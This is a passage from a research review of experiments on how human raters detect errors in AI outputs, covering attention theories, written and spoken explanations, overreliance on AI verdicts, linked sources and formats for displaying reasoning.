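Pilots, drivers and control-room staff often have to take in a message while watching something else. The best-known account of when this works is multiple resource theory. Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* presents it as a way to predict overload when people do several tasks at once. The theory treats attention as several partly separate supplies. Tasks can differ in the sense they use (sight or hearing), the kind of information they involve (words or spatial layout), and the stage of work (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Within sight, the theory also separates seeing fine detail from taking in the general surroundings. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supplies. A driver can therefore follow spoken directions more easily than written ones while steering.

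Cognitive load theory is about how people combine pieces of information that belong together, while multiple resource theory is mostly about separate tasks that compete. But both favour speech for someone whose eyes are busy. Multiple resource theory also implies that speech should help less with recordings of agents than it did in the classroom experiments, where the picture was often a diagram or an animation of something like lightning. An agent's recording shows mostly words and numbers, so a rater who hears "forty-four euros" while reading "€18.50" is using different senses but the same limited capacity for processing words.

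A rival theory, auditory preemption, holds that sound seizes attention, so people deal with a spoken message promptly but do worse at what they were already doing. Both theories predict that people will take in the message, but they differ on what happens to the other task. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt tested the two theories in *Auditory Preemption versus Multiple Resources* by having people enter phone numbers during a simulated vehicle-control task. People entered the numbers better when they heard them than when they read them.

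Wickens, Prinet and colleagues (2011), in *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions*, combined 29 studies of simulated vehicle control. People handled the interrupting task better when they heard it, but they generally did not control the vehicle any better. Lu, Wickens and colleagues (2013) added three more meta-analyses in *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design*. According to *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption*, Lu and colleagues found that people performed better when a touch signal interrupted a visual task than when another visual signal did.

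Information is easier to monitor through whichever sense is free, which is not always hearing. Medical Xpress' *Texting proves beneficial in auditory overload situations* (2013) describes soldiers in command posts, who may have to follow several radio networks, loudspeakers and live voices at once. Sharon Abel and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada tested visual aids for this situation. Text messages and a visual cue that directed attention both improved performance significantly, according to a press release from the American Institute of Physics. A rater on a noisy open-plan floor, or on a call with a colleague, might likewise do better with text.

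These results narrow the second prediction. A rater watching a recording would probably take in a spoken commentary better than captions, but the vehicle studies give little reason to expect the rater to notice more in the recording itself, such as that the agent never opened the page with the daily limit. The benefit may be larger than in those studies, because a phone number has nothing to do with steering, whereas a commentary can direct the rater's eyes to the right part of the screen, though it can also direct them away from a mistake. None of these experiments with a moving display asked people to mark an AI's errors, so the prediction for moving displays is still untested for raters. The prediction that speech gives no advantage when the display is still fits the nearly equal results that González and colleagues found with one sentence of evidence.

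### The same message in speech and text

The fourth prediction was that speech gives no gain when it repeats text the rater can already see. The Mechanical Turk and Overcooked experiments can't test it, because no group both heard and read the same words. The meta-analysis of vehicle-control studies does include this comparison. People responded to communications more accurately but more slowly when they received them as both speech and text than in one form alone. Receiving both also helped when the message was an alert or told people where to look.

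Seagull, Wickens and Loeb (2001), in *When is less more?*, studied hospital monitoring by having people check six vital signs of a simulated patient for abnormal changes while doing a manual tracking task. People saw the vital signs, heard them or did both. They noticed changes more slowly when they only heard the vital signs than when they only saw them, and doing both was no faster than seeing them alone. Their tracking suffered least when they only heard the vital signs and most when they did both, which gave them more to attend to but no new information.

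The prediction therefore looks too strong for people who are busy with something else. They can miss a written message, as some of the Overcooked players did, and a voice gives them a second chance to catch it. A rater who is already reading the agent's note beside a static form won't miss it, and would probably just read more slowly with the voice on. If the risk is that people won't notice the text, a short sound when it appears might work as well as reading it aloud.

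## Experiments in which raters read an AI's explanation

Raters can reread a written explanation, but many explanations contain little that anyone could check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is why experiments on AI explanations have produced such inconsistent results. In their view, an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer.

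### Explanations that a person can verify

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI says whether a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and a person decides whether to accept its answer. If the AI only says yes, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following the line. This takes very little working memory, whereas solving the maze means remembering which turns led nowhere. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions take very long to find but little time to check. Even with a drawn path, a line that runs through a wall shows only that the AI made a mistake, since there may still be a valid path somewhere else.

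Few of the explanations researchers have tested work like the drawn path. An AI that classifies product reviews might highlight the words that led it to call a review positive. A reader can see that "brilliant" is a positive word but still has to read the review to find out whether the writer was sarcastic. According to Fok and Weld, such explanations fail for two reasons. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the reader sees no sign of a mistake. It may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a reader who notices this still has to solve the problem from scratch.

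In most of the experiments Fok and Weld surveyed, people who had an AI's answer and explanation did no better than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The exceptions include a maze experiment and the experiment by González and colleagues, in which a sentence from Wikipedia often settled the question. Fok and Weld think it matters little, for a single decision, whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. For example, a valid path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found it by luck.

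Fok and Weld's argument fits the published results well, partly because they already knew those results when they judged which explanations were verifiable. They could have counted an explanation as verifiable because it had helped. A stricter test would first measure how much faster people can check an answer with the explanation than work it out without one, and then use that difference to predict accuracy.

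The agent's note on the expense claim doesn't help the rater verify the daily total. A line comparing that total with the limit would help, but an agent able to write one would probably not have submitted the claim. Explanations may therefore be easiest to verify when the AI is right and the rater needs them least.

An explanation can fail because it gives the rater too much to process or because it gives the rater too little reason to doubt the output. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by measuring accuracy separately for correct and wrong outputs, but not from overall accuracy alone. Overloaded raters are likely to judge both kinds of output less accurately and report more effort. Raters with too little reason to doubt are likely to accept more outputs of both kinds, which improves their decisions about correct outputs and worsens their decisions about wrong ones. They may also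 find the work easier.

### Source text or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much like checking the expense form against its receipts. They used a language model to extract five pieces of information, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three articles about threatened animals. They also had the model write plausible wrong answers, so that about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. Each of the 162 participants marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect. A third could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation but not the article.

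The rejection rates, d′ and *c* in the table are approximate, because they come from the group averages for accuracy and acceptance.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
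| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *c* | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

Neither overall accuracy nor people's confidence in their judgements differed significantly between the groups. But people with the explanation caught only half as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs. The explanation group was also the fastest, and its workload ratings were almost the same as the paragraph group's, so the explanation evidently did not give people too much to process.

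The similar d′ values suggest that the explanation mainly made people less willing to reject an answer, as the fluent summary did in the example of Carla. The d′ of 1.8 is the least certain because the false-alarm rate was so low. A rate of 1% instead of 2% would raise it to 2.1, and 3% would lower it to 1.6. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and each group's rates had stayed the same, the explanation would have looked like the best display. People who used it would have judged 95% of the answers correctly, against 90% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs, even though they would still have missed six errors in ten.

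Participants had good reason to believe the explanation, because Irons and colleagues had told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, it argued against the answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so the explanation may have pointed out some of the errors that participants caught. A more accurate description of the explanation might have made participants more suspicious, and access to the article would have let them check the answer.

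People were similarly accurate with all three displays when judging simple answers, such as the location of a study. On answers that combined several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation, who accepted far more of these answers. This is consistent with cognitive load theory, which predicts that the display matters most for complex material. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may accept an answer to avoid a difficult check. If so, load would reduce accuracy indirectly, by discouraging people from acting on their doubts.

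### Evidence with and without the AI's verdict

The explanation in that experiment mixed evidence from the article with an argument for accepting the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated the two. They asked people to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence with a confidence score. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts.

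Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on 280 of these sentences, the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of unaided people was right about roughly 71%. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences because people could still improve on the assistant's verdicts. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often people in six of these groups judged a sentence correctly when the assistant was right and when it was wrong.

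| What people saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
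| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The reasoning and verdict helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. If the extra text had overloaded people, they should have done worse in both cases, so the harm more likely came from giving them too little reason to doubt the verdict. It occurred even though Jain and colleagues told people in several places that the assistant could be misleading, and the confidence scores for these sentences were low.

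The two opposing cases are harder to interpret. People may have ignored them because they found them too long, as Jain and colleagues suggest, or the two cases may have cancelled each other out. People who saw only quotations never saw the assistant's verdict, and the quotations may have been sound even when that verdict was wrong. The result therefore shows that good quotations can still be useful when the assistant's verdict is wrong, but not that people can recognise bad quotations.

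Jain and colleagues credit Si and colleagues (2023) with finding that retrieved evidence avoids overreliance in ordinary fact-checking. Si and colleagues also found that showing people explanations for and against a claim made them less likely to follow a wrong AI but more likely to reject a correct one. The DeepMind experiment is a harder test of retrieved evidence because it used sentences that the AI often got wrong.

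Quotations also had an advantage in a system that combined people and AI. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the rest. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate on the whole set. The combined system was 89.3% accurate when the people had no help and 91.3% accurate when they had search results and quotations.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) listened to people think aloud as they answered questions with help from a language model, then ran a controlled experiment on the features of the model's responses that seemed to affect them. According to a summary of the results, explanations made people rely on the model more, but people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer if it came with sources or if its explanation was inconsistent.

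The digital health publication DHInsights describes an experiment in which lay people made diagnoses with an AI's help. When the AI was right, its written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than its answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. As in the DeepMind experiment, the explanations increased the AI's influence whether it was right or wrong.

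### Steps that the explanation leaves out

A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but nothing on the page shows that a step is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people notice different kinds of flaw. The researchers showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some people saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked everyone whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

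In the table, "relied on the AI" means that a person rated their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system at least 5 out of 7. The d′ values are approximate and use the 15.5% figure for sound reasoning as the false-alarm rate.

| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error | d′ | People who missed the flaw and relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 27.5% |
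| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 13.0% |

How much people had to hold in mind does not explain this pattern well. Readers have to remember one statement while reading another to notice a contradiction, yet people caught contradictions most often. A reader can notice a missing step only by knowing that it belongs there. Similarly, the expense rater has to know about the daily limit already, because the agent's note never mentions it.

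People who overlooked a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning. Their average agreement was 4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who saw sound reasoning and 3.30 among those who noticed a flaw. This doesn't show that missing a flaw causes agreement, because people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically.

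Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have noticed the missing step but considered it too obvious to mention. If so, the measured detection rate for omissions was lower than the true rate. But they also asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which probably made people look harder than they would in ordinary use. The task also concerned moral judgements, on which people can reasonably disagree, whereas an expense rater has a written rule to consult.

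Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues interpret the lower percentage as weaker detection, but the percentages appear to include people who saw sound reasoning, since the average for the three flawed versions alone is about 58%. Confident wording may therefore not have made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, although the difference between wordings was largest when the reasoning was missing steps.

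Omissions are also common in practice. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six AI models on 200 situations and found that omissions were the most frequent flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. One of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, classified all the reasoning, including its own, and two people who reviewed a sample agreed with 92% of its classifications.

AI models that checked the reasoning had the same weakness as people, but their instructions made a large difference. They caught 31% of omissions when told only to find errors and 79% when given a description of the three kinds of flaw, with false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. When told to look specifically for omissions, they caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A similar list, with items such as "daily total within limit", might help human raters, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

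### Raters who expect the AI to be right

Readers may also stop looking for flaws because they already believe the answer. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency among people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they knew. They answered alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers gave each person three questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and one that it had answered incorrectly.

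People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. The model's original answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied them would have done better than the average participant.

The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of these 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the right answer together from several of them. Active questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors, even though the researchers had advised everyone on how to do it, for example by asking for specific facts first and then asking about each possible answer separately.

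Some of this deference was sensible. Fok and Weld distinguish reliance that turns out well from reliance that was a good strategy given what the person knew. Someone who is right 55% of the time has good reason to follow a model that is right 75% of the time, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But a rater who always follows the model accepts every output and has a d′ of 0, so the company that pays for the ratings learns nothing from them.

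Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's original answer and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved overall, and people who read them gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. Reading both sides seems to make people less influenced by the AI's answer without helping them identify the right one.

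An offer of a £6 bonus had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about motivation, because people earned the bonus only if the model they had questioned then answered more questions correctly by imitating their questioning strategy, not for getting their own answers right.

Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people researched a model's long answers online. Some also received advice from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in the wrong ones. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, an assistant chose the quotations. Access to outside evidence may help less when people choose what to search for and already expect the AI to be right.

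Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who questioned a model outperformed both unaided people and the model. Fok and Weld count it among their exceptions. On factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because they sent more messages when the questions were harder. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people could have beaten the model by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. That would take no skill at judging explanations, and the advantage would shrink as models answered more questions correctly.

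### Easy decisions and hard ones

If people need some knowledge of their own to doubt an AI, explanations should protect them from its mistakes best on questions they can almost answer unaided. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested a profession above each biography. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against the AI's choice. The highlights were not written reasons, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about written explanations.

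Zhang and colleagues based difficulty on how much people disagreed when they had no AI help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The main analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Their scores ranged from 0.10, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% agreed.

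On easy biographies, people with highlights followed the wrong AI less often than people without them. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, then disappeared and may have reversed. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118), so the evidence is moderate and comes from one task. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights did worse than people who had no AI advice.

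The extra difficulty came from having several plausible professions to choose from, not from having more to process, since the task took similar effort for every biography. Without a firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's choice, people who were unsure found little reason in the highlighted words to doubt it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found the reverse with mazes. According to Zhang and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance in that experiment when the mazes were more complex, provided that the explanation made the answer easy to verify. The two results are compatible because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A complicated maze has one clear answer that takes many steps to find, and a drawn path removes most of those steps. An explanation can't shorten the work of judging an ambiguous biography in the same way. Checking an expense claim with many receipts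 is more like the maze, while deciding whether a dinner counts as a business expense may be more like the biography.

#### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Written explanations did help people in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Four groups saw an AI's answers. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the AI's probabilities, an explanation written by the AI, or an explanation written by an expert. The researchers chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong, so copying every answer would have earned 60%.

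Only the group with the AI's explanation scored above 60%. People with expert explanations scored 55.5%, and people with the AI's probabilities scored 47.0%. The probabilities were of little use because the AI usually gave its answer a high probability, whether the answer was right or wrong. To score above 60%, people had to overrule enough of the AI's wrong answers to outweigh any correct ones they rejected. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a reader can check each written step of a logical argument against the question.

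Another experiment used visual puzzles, in which people found the pattern in a grid of shapes and chose the missing one. A hundred people again worked with an AI that was right on six items out of ten. Seeing its written explanations did not make people more accurate than seeing its answer alone. Accuracy was highest when people saw probabilities, but not significantly higher than with the answer alone.

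The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without making them more accurate. The abstract of an August 2026 revision concluded instead that the best kind of help depends on the task, although the discussion and conclusion still describe a persuasion paradox. The revision also reported that, for the puzzles, differences between displays in how often people overruled the AI when it was wrong narrowly missed significance (p = .055). Each person saw only four wrong answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The abstract's conclusion is safer, because the puzzle results don't establish that written explanations made people less likely to overrule wrong answers.

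Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tasks to cognitive load. A reader has to translate a sentence about shapes into a picture before comparing it with the puzzle, whereas a logic question and the reasons for its answer are both in words. This would resemble the split-attention effect, since the reader has to match each phrase to part of the grid. But the quality of the explanations may also have differed. The AI had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to give it the numbers. A better test would present the same reasons both as a paragraph and as marks on the grid.

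A smaller experiment with 27 people suggests that much of the AI's influence comes from the answer itself. Participants solved a visual puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had mattered most. The analysis covered 206 cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both after they saw its answer and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% after the answer to 62.0% after the explanation, a change that could easily be due to chance.

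In the same experiment, people who had been least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had been most confident. As with the biographies, people resisted the AI mainly when they were sure of their own answer.

### Help that fades with practice

Experienced raters should have more answers of their own to compare with an AI's. The fifth prediction from the research on students was that experts gain less from explanations than novices do. Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea in a third round of experiments, after people in their pool had practised checking facts. The raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, although some of the rise may be due to which people came back.

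On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly (p = .647). Showing people the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now reduced their odds of a correct judgement by about 27% compared with working alone.

This looks like the expertise reversal effect, which cognitive load theorists attribute to the work of processing unneeded information. A simpler explanation doesn't involve load. The assistant's verdict is right on 60.5% of these sentences. If raters adopt it on a random fifth of the sentences, a rater who would be right 70% of the time alone drops to 68.1%, while one who would be right 80% of the time alone drops to 76.1%, about twice the loss. The verdict could therefore reduce practised raters' accuracy more, even if they found it no harder to read and trusted it no more than before.

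The two possible causes call for different remedies. If the problem is extra reading, a shorter explanation should help practised raters. If the problem is deference, a one-word verdict could do as much harm as a long explanation, and it would be better to have raters record their own judgement before they see the assistant's. The DeepMind results don't show which remedy would work better, but they show that a display tested on new raters may need retesting once those raters have practised. The other experiments could not have detected a change with practice, because Irons and colleagues' took 17 minutes on average and Park and colleagues showed each person a single explanation.

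## Experiments on how reasoning and sources are laid out

The split-attention effect concerns where information is placed, so the cleanest test would give every rater the same words and vary only their arrangement. The experiments on explanations changed the content instead. The first prediction was that placing evidence beside the claim it supports would raise d′ or save time, especially when a check involves many interacting elements. Several experiments come close to testing this by adding links or colours to otherwise unchanged text.

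### One summary and its source in two layouts

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) gives the example of an AI's summary of a medical record. According to the summary, the doctor ordered tests to monitor the patient's cholesterol and more tests to monitor her blood pressure. The record supports only the claim about cholesterol. The table adapts the example to two layouts.

| Layout | What the reader sees |
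|---|---|
| Separated | *Summary:* The doctor ordered tests to monitor cholesterol and more tests to monitor blood pressure. *Record, in another panel:* (other entries) Hyperlipidemia: on atorvastatin, target LDL below 70, new values requested. Hypertension: stable, continue current treatment. (other entries) |
| Integrated | The doctor ordered tests to monitor cholesterol (*record:* hyperlipidemia, new values requested) and more tests to monitor blood pressure (*record:* hypertension, stable, continue current treatment). |

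With the separated layout, the reader has to remember the claim about blood pressure while searching the record, and has to know that "hypertension" means high blood pressure to recognise the right entry. The integrated layout removes the search, so the reader only has to notice that the entry mentions no test.

Neither layout helps with anything the summary leaves out, because a missing entry has no claim to go beside. For the same reason, printing each receipt next to its line on the expense form would not show the daily limit.

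### Links from a summary to its source

Kambhamettu and colleagues built a display, close to the integrated layout, that shows the summary and the record side by side. When the reader points at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the record changes colour. Twenty people, with a median age of about 60, answered eight questions about medical notes and had these links for half of the questions. Four questions concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors. People had to select every correct option out of five, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

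On the summaries with errors, people answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with the links and 5 of 40 without them. They also took 1.8 minutes with the links instead of 2.9. On summaries that doctors had verified, they answered 90% correctly with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated the questions as about equally difficult with and without the links, so ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

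The experiment didn't measure a detection rate, because people answered questions about the patient instead of accepting or rejecting the summary. A missing link was also a clue to accuracy, since the phrase might have no basis in the record. Doctors who checked 159 links judged 129 completely correct and 12 incorrect, and the incorrect ones resulted mostly from errors in the summaries.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested links in a task closer to a rater's work. In their system, a language model writes a summary of a basketball game but puts a reference to a cell in the statistics table wherever a number belongs. Software then copies in the numbers, and readers can point at a number to see which cell it came from. Sixty people each judged whether four summaries were correct, two with links and two without. To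 create errors, the researchers redirected one reference to a different cell whose value was within 2 of the right one.

People took about 20% less time with the links and found the task easier, but they were no more likely to find the errors. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, because it produced only about 120 judgements of each kind. The errors may also have been hard to catch with links, because a wrong number always matched the cell it linked to. The reader had to notice that the cell belonged to the wrong player or column. Similarly, if the expense agent took the price of lunch from another day's receipt and linked to that receipt, the two amounts would match.

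### Highlighted reasoning

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, compared highlighted and plain responses with identical wording. They had language models mark the key facts in a question and the phrases in their reasoning that used those facts, and software showed each matching pair in the same colour. The researchers then removed the marks from 120 responses, half of them wrong, to make the plain versions. Sixty-three students each judged ten responses to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per response. The values of d′ and *c* are approximate because they come from group averages.

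| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per response | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Correct responses accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong responses rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| *c* | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Highlighting cut the time people took by about a quarter but made them more willing to accept a response, whether or not it was correct. Judging by the spread between participants, the drop in accuracy on wrong responses is probably real, but the gain on correct ones could easily be due to chance. The fall in d′ (how well people told correct responses from wrong ones) is less certain than the shift in *c* (their bias toward accepting).

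Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights could still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. On their figures, accuracy would rise if fewer than about a quarter of the responses were wrong. If 5% were wrong, it would rise by 4.5 percentage points, but people would miss 45% of the errors instead of 28%.

Matching colours helped the students who learned about electrical circuits from a diagram, but there the researchers, who knew the subject, chose what to connect. In the highlighting experiment, the model that made the mistake also chose the highlights, and a model that overlooks a fact will probably leave it unmarked. An expense agent might highlight the dinner total and the price of the wine but not the daily limit, which would draw the rater's attention away from the error.

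The three experiments may have had different results because their links showed raters different things when the answer was wrong. In the medical summaries, a link could lead to an entry that contradicted the claim. In the basketball summaries, it led to a matching number, and in the highlighted reasoning, it connected two phrases that the model itself had paired. If this explanation is right, links help raters when they lead to a contradiction, but may mislead them if the linked text seems to match. No experiment has tested this, but researchers could do so by inserting both errors that the linked text contradicts and errors that it seems to support into the same set of summaries.

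### Sources that people do not open

These displays kept the source on the screen, but chatbots often put it behind a link. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users pointed at references and clicked on them at low rates on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

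People may look at more evidence when it is on the same page as the claim. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could open documents next to the claim, and about two-thirds of participants opened every document. The researchers think this was partly because opening a document took less effort than following a link to another website. But the explanations also referred to the documents, and the comparison is between separate studies, so it can't show how much the placement mattered. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites similar evidence that people use sources more when they can expand them within the page.

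Showing people which sources are worth opening may also help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking how uncertain a model was. When the marks applied to the relations stated in an answer, people clicked on links in 20.4% of cases where the AI was wrong and 11.8% where it was right. With marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words), people checked no more often when the AI was wrong.

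### Plain reasoning and three interactive formats

Some researchers have changed how the reasoning itself is laid out. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school-level math word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

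The plain format presented the problem, the steps and the answer as ordinary text. The three interactive formats showed the problem and a summary of its key quantities in a left panel and the reasoning in a right panel. They gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. One showed the reasoning as text, another as simplified computer code, and the third as a graph with arrows from the given quantities to the result.

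| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly better at judging solutions and locating the wrong step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, probably by mistake, so the pairwise comparisons are safer evidence.

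The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment could barely measure how often students rejected correct solutions, and the interactive formats may simply have made students more suspicious. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence, since students couldn't find that step through suspicion alone.

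Even so, the experiment can't show which feature helped. The change relevant to split attention was putting the problem beside the reasoning, but a summary, colours and buttons were added too. The summary may have made some errors unusually easy to catch, because the errors were in the reasoning steps and the summary presumably still gave the right quantities. In ordinary use, a model that misread a quantity might repeat the mistake in its summary.

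### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Plain reasoning did much better in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5 answer questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six non-interactive formats. They kept only questions that it answered correctly in every format, then inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into some responses. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in six responses to the same question, one in each format. At the end, they chose the format that had made errors easiest to locate and the one they preferred overall.

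| Format | False alarms | Wrong step located | Chosen as best for locating errors | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 4 of 50 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 10 of 50 | 22% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 12.5% | 73.2% | 2 of 50 | 0% |
| Plan followed by solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 5 of 50 | 26% |
| Smaller questions solved in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 13 of 50 | 22% |
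| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 6 of 50 | 14% |

Plain reasoning had the fewest false alarms and the highest rate of located errors, and participants rated it the easiest to understand. Most people chose the format that divides a problem into smaller questions as the best for locating errors. That format had the most false alarms, but their choice was reasonable because they located 90.5% of the errors in it. More people chose plain reasoning than any other format as the best for noticing that an error existed.

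The differences in false alarms also rest on few judgments. Each person judged only one response per format in this task, and some of those responses contained errors. The percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms out of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 out of 24 for the smaller questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The differences in locating errors are larger, but the formats did not contain the same errors. For the general-knowledge questions, Lim and colleagues inserted errors only into the smaller questions and the template.

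### Why plain reasoning did well in one study and badly in the other

The two studies compared plain reasoning with different formats. Zhou and colleagues presented one solution in four ways, three of which used buttons and colours. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the responses differed in wording, length and detail. A plan followed by a solution gives the reader more text to check, and the reader may mistake a difference between the two for an error. The results from Lim and colleagues therefore aren't evidence against interactive displays of the same reasoning.

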